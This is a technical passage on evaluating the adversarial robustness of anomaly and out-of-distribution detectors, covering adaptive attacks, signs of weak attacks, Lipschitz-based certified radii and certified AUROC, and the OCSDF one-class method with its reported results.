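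The substitute is a small network that takes a patch's vector and predicts the patch's nearest-neighbour distance. Khan and Krawczyk trained it on 50 additional normal images per product category. Its predictions ranked patches much as the real search did, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every category. PGD takes its gradients from the substitute, and the real detector then scores the altered image.

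They attacked both normal and defective images, using 20 steps and an l∞ budget of 8/255. With four normal images for comparison, AUROC fell on all three of their collections of product photographs:

| Dataset | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% |

A better-aimed attack might lower these figures further. On a defective image, the attack reduces the distances of the defective patches but increases those of the normal patches. The image's score depends on its largest distances, so the image becomes easier to detect if a normal patch's distance becomes one of the largest.

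### Other obstacles to the gradient

Changing the scale of a score can also disable an attack, even when the change looks harmless. Suppose a detector reports exp(−D) instead of −D, where D is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Both versions rank all inputs in the same order, so with matching thresholds they make the same decisions. But if D is 200, single-precision arithmetic rounds exp(−D) to zero, and the gradient also becomes zero. Values of D this large are common, because for Gaussian data the average D equals the number of dimensions, which is often several hundred. The tester should therefore attack −D, even if the detector reports exp(−D).

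Some detectors process the input before scoring it. Lee and colleagues improve their Mahalanobis score by first changing every test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which they found helps separate normal images from OOD ones. This change uses the sign of a gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem by running the real operation when computing the score and substituting a smooth one when computing the gradient. Similarly, when Gursoy and Mansard attacked TriScore, they treated one awkward term as a constant in the gradient calculation.

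Lee and colleagues also compute a Mahalanobis score at each of several layers and combine the scores in a weighted sum. An anomaly hidden at the last layer may still be detectable at an earlier one, so the attacker should follow the gradient of the weighted sum. If a detector instead flags an input whenever any layer's score falls below its threshold, the attack has to raise every layer's score above its threshold.

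Attacks on randomised scores need a further adjustment, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. Khan and Krawczyk used it to test their own defence, which takes the median distance for each patch across the image and seven copies shifted at random by up to seven pixels. A second component of the defence tries to remove the effect of an attack from the features. On MVTec-AD, the defended detector had an AUROC of 76.2% under the ordinary attack and 67.1% under an adaptive attack that combined EOT with BPDA.

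The result for a randomised detector also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If an altered anomaly has a 20% chance of passing each time and the draws are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions.

Ready-made attack suites may not fit a detector. The widely used AutoAttack runs four attacks on each input and keeps the most damaging result. One of its losses divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. A distance detector has one output and a normal-versus-anomalous classifier has two, so neither has a third. The tester can keep the suite's search methods and replace the loss with the detector's score. Khan and Krawczyk did not use AutoAttack because their detector has no classifier outputs to attack. They point out that AutoAttack would need the same substitute network as their own attack.

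### An adaptive attack on a Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis score gained an early reputation for catching altered images because it detected attacks on the classifier at high rates. Lee and colleagues reported that it caught 95.8% of CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The threshold they used accepted 95% of normal images.

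In July 2026, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* described a test on much stranger images. Each starts as an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph that the classifier labels correctly. The attack must change the photograph by at least a given amount while keeping the classifier's label the same, whereas a usual attack may change it by at most a given amount. At an l2 size of about 12, roughly seven times the most that an l∞ budget of 8/255 permits, the photograph turns into coloured noise. In a pilot, five people correctly named the object in 85% of the original photographs and 9% of those changed this much.

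A useful detector should flag these images even though the classifier's label has not changed. As mentioned earlier, the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them until the attack took it into account. That adaptive attack, on a ResNet-18 network, minimised

classification loss + λ · Mahalanobis distance

while keeping the change at an l2 size of about 12. With λ = 0.001, the detector flagged none of the images and the classifier still gave every one its original label. Larger weights made the attack worse at keeping the label, which survived on 77% of images at λ = 0.05 and on 11% at λ = 1.

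Changing the design of the detector did not help. Attacking two layers together reduced detection to 0%, whether the detector used one shared covariance matrix or a separate matrix for each class. A nearest-neighbour score based on the angle between feature vectors never flagged the strange images, even without an adaptive attack. The Mahalanobis attack also worked on a network trained to resist ordinary attacks.

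These results show that inputs can get high normality scores even when they look nothing like the normal data. They don't show how small a change can hide an anomaly, because the attack sets a minimum size for the change but no maximum. The evidence on smaller changes comes from tests that limit the size of the change, such as those of Azizmalayeri and colleagues.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

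A defence can make gradients useless to the attacker without making the score any harder to fool, which is known as gradient masking. Several patterns in the results suggest masking or a poorly run attack:

- More steps or restarts keep lowering AUROC. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried up to 100 steps and found that AUROC levelled off after about 10 for two earlier defences, but only after about 50 for their own.
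- One step does as much damage as many. On MPDD, Khan and Krawczyk's measure of how well the defended detector locates defects was 57.3% after a single-step attack and 59.2% after 20 steps of PGD.
- An attack with more information does worse. On VisA, the defended detector's AUROC was 62.5% under the adaptive attack and 61.8% under the ordinary one.
- Random search, or an attack transferred from another model, succeeds where the direct attack fails.
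- Many gradients are exactly zero or numerically invalid.
- AUROC stays high at enormous budgets. With an l∞ budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can replace any anomaly with a copy of the highest-scoring normal image, so AUROC should fall almost to zero.

Khan and Krawczyk conclude that their adaptive test rules out misleading gradients, but the results on VisA and MPDD make this doubtful because they suggest that neither attack reliably found the worst case. They also cite the smooth decline in AUROC as the budget grows, but they stopped at 16/255, where AUROC on MVTec-AD was still 67.0% under the ordinary attack. Continuing to much larger budgets would have been a better check.

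A badly set threshold can also make a detector look robust. In the July 2026 study, a detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to withstand the adaptive attack when its threshold was set using the same images the detector was fitted on. With that threshold, it wrongly flagged 77% of new normal images. The apparent robustness disappeared when the threshold was set using separate images.

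### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, because anyone with access to the detector can check the size of the change and the resulting score. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. For example, the one-step attack on the pump reading (5, 3) failed at a budget of 2.6, but an attack with three smaller steps succeeded at the same budget.

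An AUROC measured under attack is an upper bound on the AUROC under the strongest possible attack. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues added AutoAttack to the tests of their defence, its AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked fell by only half a percentage point, to 68.8%. This close agreement between two strong attacks makes a large hidden weakness less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

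The same uncertainty affects comparisons between detectors. If one detector keeps an AUROC of 70% under an attack and another keeps 60%, the first may be more robust, or its gradients may be harder to follow. Running the same attack on both does not show which explanation is right, because each detector may need its own attack.

A certificate provides the missing lower bound on the attack budget. For the faulty pump reading at (0, 4), the signed-distance certificate rules out any successful attack with an l2 budget below 2, and the attack described earlier succeeds at 2, so 2 is the smallest budget that gets this reading past the detector.

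## From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

The signed-distance certificate for the pump is one case of a rule that works for any score with a known Lipschitz constant.

### The certified radius

Suppose that a score s has Lipschitz constant L and that an anomaly x scores below the threshold τ. By the definition of L, a change δ can raise the score to at most s(x) + L‖δ‖. The detector accepts the altered input only if its score reaches τ, so a successful attack needs

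‖δ‖ ≥ (τ − s(x)) / L

The right-hand side is the certified radius, and any attack with a smaller budget fails. By the same argument, a perturbation smaller than (s(x) − τ) / L cannot cause a false alarm on a normal input.

Classifiers have a similar certificate. For l2 attacks, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) computes it by dividing the gap between the two highest outputs by L√2. The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers one output while raising the other. A normality score has only one output and a fixed threshold, so its certificate doesn't need this factor. Once L is known, computing either certificate takes one run of the network.

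Only the ratio of the gap to L matters, because rescaling every score changes both by the same factor. A small L is therefore evidence of robustness only if the gaps are large relative to it. L must also use the same norm and input scale as the budget, so it must include the effect of any standardisation of the pixel values.

### The constants of the four scores

The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any k. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) proves this using only the triangle inequality. Let t be the distance from x to its k-th nearest stored point, so that k stored points lie within t of x. After x moves by a length m, those k points all lie within t + m of the new position, so the new k-th distance is at most t + m. The same argument for the reverse move shows that the distance cannot fall by more than m.

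The mean of the k smallest distances also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because each distance in it changes by at most m. The sum of these distances has a constant of at most k, but using it instead of the mean doesn't weaken the certificate, because the gap between the score and the equivalent threshold is also k times as large.

The unsquared Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean length of z − μ_c after multiplication by Σ^(−1/2). This multiplication stretches vectors most in the direction where normal data varies least, by a factor of 1/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and the variance in that direction. The distance therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/√λ_min in z, and taking the minimum over classes does not raise it.

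For the pump, λ_min is 0.5 and L is √2 (about 1.41). The threshold of −8 on the squared score becomes −2.83. The reading (0, 4) scores −5.66, so its gap is 2.83 and its certified radius is 2, which equals the length of the shortest successful move. The reading (5, 0) scores −3.54, which gives a radius of 0.5, although an attacker needs a move of 1. This radius is too small because the certificate divides the gap by L, while the score between (5, 0) and the accepted region rises at only half that rate.

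A direction with almost no variance can make the certificate useless. If λ_min is 0.0001, L is 100. Adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue keeps L below 10, but the score then gives less weight to deviations in the directions with the least variance, which may be where anomalies are easiest to detect.

Taking the square root gives the score a global Lipschitz constant, which the squared version lacks. Every decision stays the same as long as the operator also takes the square root of the threshold.

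**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** Taking the square root doesn't work for this score, because a difference of two squared distances can be negative. For the pump with two modes, the reading (0, 0) gives 0 − 0.93 = −0.93. The difference generally has no global Lipschitz constant, since one squared distance can grow faster than the other. A builder could subtract the unsquared distances instead. The overall Gaussian is at least as wide as the class Gaussian in every direction, so this version has a constant of at most 2/√λ_min. However, it may rank inputs differently, and the results of Ren and colleagues don't automatically apply to it.

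The exact signed distance function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving a point by a length m changes its signed distance to the boundary by at most m. A network that approximates this function needs its own bound.

| Score | Lipschitz constant in the space where distances are measured |
|---|---|
| k-th nearest-neighbour distance | 1 |
| Mean of the k nearest distances | at most 1 |
| Sum of the k nearest distances | at most k |
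| Mahalanobis distance | 1/√λ_min |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | none |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | none in general |
| Exact signed distance | 1 |

### Adding the feature extractor

When a score is computed on features, L also has to account for the feature extractor. Because the detector applies the feature extractor and then the score, its L is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants.

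Suppose that a feature extractor never stretches l2 distances by more than 20 and the score is minus the k-th nearest-neighbour distance between its features. Then L = 20. An anomaly that scores −3 against a threshold of −1 has a certified radius of

(−1 − (−3)) / 20 = 0.1

in l2. For a 32×32 colour image, dividing by √3,072 gives an l∞ radius of 0.0018, or 0.46/255. That is less than half a step of a stored colour value, so the converted radius rules out no attack on an ordinary image file. The l2 radius is more useful. It covers, for example, a change of one step in any 650 of the 3,072 values. To cover every l∞ attack of size 8/255 with the same gap of 2, L would have to be about 1.15 or less.

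Sun and colleagues add another stage that scales each feature vector to length 1. This scaling has no Lipschitz constant near the origin. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart before scaling and 2 apart afterwards, so the distance grows a thousandfold. Among vectors of length at least m, the constant is 1/m.

That minimum length has to hold for altered inputs too, because an attacker can shorten the feature vector. If the original vector has length 10 and the extractor's constant is 20, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shorten the vector by at most 2, leaving a length of at least 8. The two stages together therefore have a constant of at most 20/8 = 2.5 within that budget. Alternatively, the builder can divide each vector by its length or by m, whichever is larger, which guarantees a constant of 1/m for that step everywhere.

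Scaling does help the squared Mahalanobis score, because it keeps all vectors and class means within distance 1 of the origin, where the score's Lipschitz constant is at most 4/λ_min.

### Certified AUROC

A certified radius protects one input. AUROC depends on pairs, and a bound on it follows from the same inequality. With an attack budget of ε, the score of a normal input can fall by at most Lε and the score of an anomaly can rise by at most Lε. A pair therefore stays in the right order if the normal input originally scored more than 2Lε higher. The share of such pairs is the certified AUROC:

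certified AUROC = ∫ F₀(t) p₁(t + 2Lε) dt

Here p₁ is the density of the unattacked normal scores, and F₀(t) is the share of unattacked anomalies that score below t. If the attacker can change only anomalies, Lε replaces 2Lε. The calculation uses only the unattacked scores and L, so it doesn't require running an attack.

The earlier AUROCs of 60% and 36% came from shifting invented scores by 2 points. They are certified AUROCs for L = 1 and ε = 2.

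In a smoother example, normal and anomaly scores are Gaussian with means 1 and 0, both with standard deviation 0.3, and L = 1. The gap between a random normal score and a random anomaly score then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.42. The AUROC bound is the probability that this gap exceeds the amount by which an attacker can reduce it.

| Attack | Gap an attacker can close | AUROC is at least |
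|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% |
| Anomalies only, ε = 0.25 | 0.25 | 96.1% |
| Both sides, ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 88.1% |

With L = 2, an attacker who perturbs inputs on both sides could close the average gap of 1, and the bound would drop to 50%.

The same shift gives a certified FPR95. At a threshold of 0.51, the detector accepts 95% of unaltered normal inputs and 4.6% of unaltered anomalies. With ε = 0.25, only anomalies that originally scored at least 0.26 can reach the threshold, so FPR95 is at most 19.6%. An attack on the anomalies could lower AUROC by up to 3 points while letting through up to about four times as many anomalies.

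Béthune and colleagues introduced certified AUROC for the case L = 1, but their formula has p₁(t − 2ε) where this derivation has p₁(t + 2ε). The minus sign must be an error. In the Gaussian example it would give a lower bound of 99.98%, which is higher than the AUROC without an attack. That is impossible because an attacker can always change nothing. The inequalities in their proof, in which normal scores can fall by ε and anomaly scores can rise by ε, also lead to the plus sign. The published ICML version has the same minus sign. Their measured certificates fall as the budget grows, as they should, so the error does not seem to have affected the results.

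### Multiplying the layers

The guarantee requires a value for L, which is hard to compute for a neural network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating L to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. An efficient general method therefore probably doesn't exist. A certificate can use an upper bound on L instead. If the true constant is 2 and the bound is 20, the certificate is still valid, but the radius it guarantees is ten times smaller than it could be.

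The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W has an l2 constant equal to the largest singular value of W, and ReLU has a constant of 1.

This product is loose because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose that one layer sends (a, b) to (10a, b/10) and the next sends (a, b) to (a/10, 10b). Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they return every point to where it started, which is a map with a constant of 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a more extreme case with two ReLU units:

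y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. In published measurements, the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. A detector with a bound this loose may resist attacks well and still have a certificate too small to use.

### Tighter global bounds

Better methods use the fact that a ReLU unit's slope always lies between 0 and 1. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the layer product gives a bound of √13 × √2, or about 5.1. Limiting each unit's slope to between 0 and 1 keeps the slope of f between −2 and 3, which lowers the bound to 3. The true constant is 1, because f(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

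The difference between 3 and 1 comes from the biases, the constants that a network adds before each ReLU. With some biases, only one of the two units could be active, and the slope would be 3. Kuang and colleagues point out that methods based only on slopes ignore the actual biases and have to assume the worst ones.

LipSDP applies the slope rule to a whole network at once. It finds the smallest number t that satisfies a matrix inequality built from the weights, and √t is the bound on L (reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). The original method allowed a full matrix of multipliers in that inequality, but researchers found counterexamples to the full-matrix version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a diagonal matrix, which avoids them. A bound that can fall below the true constant guarantees nothing, so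 anyone computing a certificate needs to know which version their software uses.

The inequality grows with the depth of the network, so LipSDP is slow and uses a lot of memory on deep networks. ECLipsE splits the problem into one small step per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the problem into one about eigenvalues and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound.

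Kuang and colleagues found that a much simpler step can achieve part of the improvement. Dividing the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the layer product. They searched for the scaling that minimizes this product and tested the method on a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer. The last column shows the certified radius for a score gap of 2 if each bound were the L of a complete detector.

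| Method | Upper bound on L | Radius for a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 26.78 | 0.075 |
| Layer product after rescaling | 21.94 | 0.091 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 0.112 |

Rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction in 31 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 46 seconds for ECLipsE. But even ECLipsE's radius is only about one and a half times that of the plain product, so on this network a better bound cannot replace a smoother score.

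### Local bounds and exact solvers

A certificate for a budget ε can use a local bound on the score's steepness, since only points within ε of the input matter. The bound must hold throughout that neighbourhood, because the gradient can be much smaller at the input than nearby.

For the pump reading (5, 0), a local bound on the slope certifies a larger radius than the 0.5 obtained from the global constant of the Mahalanobis distance. The squared score has no global constant, but its slope never exceeds 5.98 within 0.75 of (5, 0). The reading scores −12.5 and has to gain 4.5 points to reach the threshold of −8. That takes a move of at least 4.5/5.98, which is just over 0.75, so the local certificate covers a radius of 0.75, compared with a length of 1 for the shortest successful move.

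Local methods for networks typically work out the range of values each unit can take within the neighbourhood. A ReLU unit whose input stays negative throughout contributes nothing, and one whose input stays positive is linear. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) applies this idea to the layer-by-layer method. It offers a more accurate version and several faster ones, and the faster version with a closed-form solution can give looser bounds. Kuang and colleagues note that bounds based on such ranges become uninformative when the neighbourhood is large. The bounds also have to be recomputed for every input, and computing a certified AUROC then requires shifting each score by its own amount.

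A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay active, so its Lipschitz constant over a region is the steepest slope among the linear pieces there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute that slope exactly with mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's on or off state as an integer. The worst-case running time is exponential, but solvers are usually much faster. The method handles the l1 and l∞ norms for networks with a single output, which suits a normality score. A constant computed for l∞ gives an l∞ radius directly, without the loss from dividing an l2 radius by √d.

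### Sampled gradients

The estimate of L that takes the least computation is the largest gradient found at a set of sample inputs. The score may be steeper between the samples, so this estimate is only a lower bound on L and gives no certificate. Suppose the largest sampled gradient were 5 in the earlier case, where the gap is 2 and L = 20. The formula would give a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and an attack with a budget of 0.2 might succeed inside the supposedly safe region.

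Béthune and colleagues took the largest gradient over the training set for an ordinary network on five two-dimensional toy datasets. It ranged from 26.66 to 1,421.41, and they correctly label these values as lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant L. Such values are still a useful check on the other methods, because a claimed upper bound is wrong if it is smaller than even one sampled gradient. They also limit the radius that a global certificate can guarantee. With L at least 1,421, a gap of 2 cannot certify a radius above 0.0014.

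Some papers call a guarantee conditional if it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) distinguishes full certificates, for networks whose global constant is known, from conditional ones, which hold only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant. If nobody has proved that condition, the result should be grouped with the evidence from attacks.

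### Networks without a usable constant

Some common network components have no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer in a transformer computes weights from its input and then applies them to the same input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the values it receives, and Brau and colleagues note that its sensitivity diverges as that spread approaches zero. The global certificate therefore does not apply to the Mahalanobis score that Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked, which uses vision transformer features. Because pixel values have a limited range, a constant over that range can be finite, but it is not necessarily small. Some modified attention layers have a global constant, though Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional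 networks.

If a trained network has a huge bound, the remaining option is to train another network to keep the bound small. Kuang and colleagues constrained the layer product during training and replaced ReLU with pairs of cosine and sine units, which together preserve the size of a small change. On classification tasks, this gave a lower training objective than four established kinds of constrained layer at most of the bounds they tried. The layer product can thus be a practical bound for a network trained to keep it small, even though it is very loose for an ordinary network.

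Keeping the bound small can reduce accuracy. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a detector for tabular data that reconstructs each input from a compressed code. Holding the layer product of the reconstructing network near 1 lowered the detector's mean AUROC from 90.8% to 85.1%. That bound limits how far the reconstructions of unfamiliar inputs can drift from a fixed reference. Because it covers only part of the score, a certificate against evasion would also need bounds on the remaining stages.

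## Learning a signed distance with a 1-Lipschitz network

A builder can choose layers that keep L at 1 whatever weights training produces, instead of bounding the network afterward. Béthune and colleagues do this in their One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF) method. Their network maps a raw input to one number that approximates the signed distance to the edge of the normal data. Since L = 1, the certified radius of an input is the gap between its score and the threshold.

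### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Each dense layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix. A square orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its l2 Lipschitz constant is 1. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix W, and the iterative Björck algorithm replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix before the layer uses it.

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shrink the distance between inputs. For example, it turns both (3, −2) and (3, −1) into (3, 0), which removes the distance of 1 between them. Béthune and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts the values within each group. It turns the same two vectors into (−2, 3) and (−1, 3), which are still 1 apart. A true signed distance changes by 1 for every unit moved straight towards the boundary. A network whose layers keep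 shrinking differences could not reproduce that slope, even though it would satisfy the Lipschitz constraint.

Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal than dense layers. The image version of OCSDF has eleven convolutional layers and one dense layer. It uses orthogonal convolution kernels with a correction factor that keeps the upper bound on L valid, and it shrinks the image by replacing each 2×2 block of values with its l2 norm. Iterative procedures such as Björck's make matrices only approximately orthogonal, so anyone relying on the certificate should check the finished weights. A 1% error in each of the twelve layers would raise the Lipschitz constant to about 1.13.

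### The loss function

OCSDF trains on normal examples, labelled y = 1, and artificial negatives, labelled y = −1. Its loss is the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein (HKR) loss:

loss = λ · max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x)

The first term, the hinge, penalises a normal example that scores below the margin m or a negative that scores above −m. The second term lowers the loss without limit as normal scores rise and negative scores fall. With λ = 100 and m = 0.05, a normal example has a loss of 100 × 0.03 − 0.02 = 2.98 if it scores 0.02, and a loss of −1 if it scores 1.

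The second term would make an ordinary network's scores grow without bound, but in a 1-Lipschitz network the scores of two inputs can differ by at most the distance between them. The reward is therefore largest when the score follows distance.

### The theorem

Béthune and colleagues prove that the function with the lowest loss is the signed distance, shifted by a constant, if the negatives meet three conditions:

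- They all lie within a bounded region B that also contains the normal data.
- None of them lies within 2ε of the normal region 𝒳.
- They have some probability of appearing in every part of B that is at least 2ε from 𝒳.

With m = ε, the best 1-Lipschitz function f* then satisfies

S(x) = f*(x) − m

for every x in the normal region or among the possible negatives. Here ε is half the width of the gap between the two groups and has nothing to do with an attack budget. The theorem gives no formula for the score inside the gap.

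In the pump example, the normal region is the disc of radius 2. If ε = 0.5, the negatives fill the part of B at least 3 from the origin. The best function is f*(x) = 2.5 − ‖x‖, which equals 0.5 at the edge of the disc and −0.5 where the negatives begin. The faulty reading (0, 4) gets −1.5, and subtracting m gives its signed distance to the disc, −2.

The theorem allows any positive λ, but its proof assumes that the best function brings the hinge term to zero, which a small λ does not ensure. Suppose that normal values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line and ε = 1. Almost 99% of the negatives lie near −2, about 1% lie near 12, and a negligible share covers the rest of B. Raising the score near 12 above −1 adds a penalty on that 1%, but it also lets the scores of the normal values between 5 and 10 rise. If λ is below about 49, this change lowers the total loss, so the signed distance is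 not the best function. The experiments used λ from 100 to 1,000, which makes this problem less likely, though it could still happen on a side with very few negatives.

The certificate requires only that the network be 1-Lipschitz, so it does not depend on the theorem and holds even if the network has learned something quite different from the signed distance.

### Moving the negatives towards the boundary

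The second and third conditions on the negatives refer to the normal region, which nobody knows. OCSDF therefore uses the current network to estimate where the boundary lies:

1. Draw random points z from B. For images, B contains every possible combination of pixel values. For tabular data, it is a box whose sides are ten standard deviations long.
2. Pick a random number η between 0 and 1 for each point.
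3. Move each point T times by the step below, and return it to B if it leaves.
4. Update the network on a batch of normal examples and these negatives, then start again.

The step comes from the Newton–Raphson method for solving equations:

z ← z − (η/T) · (f(z) + ε) · ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²

The update treats the score f as linear and moves toward points where f = −ε. Dividing by the squared norm of the gradient corrects for a slope below 1. Because η is random, some negatives stay far out while others move closer.

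With the pump's best function, a negative at (0, 5) scores −2.5. One step with T = 1 and η = 1 moves it to (0, 3), where it scores −0.5. With T = 4, each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to (0, 3), so the point stops at (0, 3.63). With the 16 or 32 steps used for images, the printed formula leaves at least about 36% of the original distance when the slope is constant. Random points in image space almost always start far from the data, so the negatives may rarely reach the zone just outside the boundary, where the theorem requires some of them to be.

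Random points can also land inside the normal region and get the wrong label. This would happen to 16% of the points in a disc of radius 5 around the pump's origin. Béthune and colleagues assume that real normal examples are much denser there and outweigh the mislabelled points. Images rarely have this problem, because random pixels almost never form a normal image.

In the full version of the method, the network trains to convergence before each new round of negatives. If the negatives meet the theorem's conditions in one round and the network learns the exact best function, the next round's negatives also meet them. A faster "lazy" version makes only a fixed number of updates per round. Béthune and colleagues warn that it can oscillate and lose the theorem's guarantee, but they used it for all the tabular and image results below.

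### Results on toy and tabular data

On five two-dimensional toy datasets, OCSDF learned contours that followed the shape of the data. An ordinary network trained on the same kind of negatives had the local Lipschitz constants given earlier, of at least 27 to 1,421. Constants this large show that its raw scores don't measure distance. By themselves, they don't show that an attacker needs only a tiny change, because a certified radius depends on the ratio of the score gap to L, and the network's outputs also quickly grew above 1,000 in magnitude.

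The tabular test covered 19 anomaly-detection datasets with 3 to 400 columns. The training data included unlabelled anomalies. OCSDF's average rank by AUROC was 7.1 among 15 methods. Isolation Forest, which isolates unusual points with random splits, had the best average rank at 4.5, and nearest-neighbour search had 7.8. OCSDF's AUROC ranged from 46.0% on speech data to 99.1% on Shuttle. These figures are slightly biased in OCSDF's favour because Béthune and colleagues tried four margins on each dataset and reported the best average.

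The OCSDF paper describes its method as a parametric form of nearest-neighbour search, since it learns a distance without storing the data. The two methods have similar average ranks, but their results on individual datasets differ widely. On breastw, nearest neighbours reached 97.0% and OCSDF 82.6%. On the http intrusion data, nearest neighbours reached only 3.4%, probably because the 2,211 anomalies in the training set lay close to each other. OCSDF averaged 67.5% there, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs.

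OCSDF's results were similar when it was trained only on normal data. AUROC rose from 95.9% to 98.3% on thyroid and fell from 87.1% to 83.8% on smtp. Béthune and colleagues report no certified AUROC or attack results for any tabular dataset, although l2 distance is often more meaningful for measured quantities than for pixels.

### Certified and attacked AUROC on images

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalous. The table gives the mean over the ten classes. "Certified" is the lower bound derived in the previous section when both normal inputs and anomalies are attacked. "Attacked" is the AUROC they measured under l2 PGD with three random restarts.

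| l2 budget | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | not given | 57.4% | not given |
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| 16/255 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 48.8% | 58.2% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 91.8% | 38.4% | 56.7% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 89.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |
| 144/255 | not given | 83.1% | not given | 48.4% |
| 255/255 | not given | 68.2% | not given | 39.8% |

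On MNIST, the certificate is useful at small budgets. If the attacker can change only anomalies, the scores shift half as far, so each certified figure also holds at twice the listed budget. The MNIST bound against such an attacker is therefore 78.4% at 72/255 and 57.5% at 144/255.

The results differ widely between digits, which the mean does not show. At 72/255, the certified AUROC was 96.2% with the digit 1 as the normal class and 14.1% with the digit 2. Without an attack, the AUROCs were 99.8% and 90.6%. A strong certificate requires the scores of normal and anomalous images to be far apart, which a high AUROC on clean images does not guarantee.

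The scale of the MNIST radii is uncertain. The network takes pixel values from −1 to 1, and Béthune and colleagues mention converting the radius for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. If the MNIST radii use the network's scale, 72/255 corresponds to 36/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

The CIFAR-10 certificate has almost no practical value. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 50%, counting ties as half, and no attack can lower it. OCSDF's certified AUROC is below 50% from 16/255 onwards. Its measured AUROC at 72/255 is 53.9%, which is only slightly above 50% but far above the 9.2% of Deep SVDD, an earlier neural one-class detector without a Lipschitz constraint. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Deep SVDD does better than OCSDF, with 64.8% compared with 57.4%.

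The certified and attacked columns probably come from different trained networks. The certified figures are averages over several runs, while the attack results come from one run. For the digit 1, AUROC under attack at 8/255 was 99.1%, below the certified 99.7%. A single network with a valid Lipschitz constant could not produce both figures. The columns therefore don't give lower and upper bounds on the worst-case AUROC of any one network.

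### A later test with larger attacks

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, attacked OCSDF as a baseline for their own detector, which measures nearest-neighbour distances on robust pretrained features. They attacked normal images and anomalies, using an l∞ budget of 4/255, with 100 steps of PGD from one random start and with AutoAttack. OCSDF's AUROC fell much further than it had in the original tests:

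| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.5% | 57.1% |
| PGD, l∞ 4/255 | 68.9% | 31.3% |
| AutoAttack, l∞ 4/255 | 66.2% | 26.9% |
| Largest l2 change this budget permits | 112/255 | 222/255 |
| Certified AUROC at l2 72/255 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The 4/255 budget is in the l∞ norm and the 72/255 budget is in the l2 norm, so the smaller number does not mean that the certificate failed. For images at their native size, the conversion described earlier gives the l2 sizes in the table, and both exceed the largest radius for which Béthune and colleagues report a certificate. Conversely, an l2 radius of 72/255 covers l∞ attacks only up to 2.6/255 on MNIST and 1.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

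A certified AUROC cannot rise as the budget grows, so the MNIST bound is at most 57.5% at 112/255 and the CIFAR-10 bound is at most 22.5% at 222/255. All four AUROCs measured under attack are above these values, which is consistent with the certificate.

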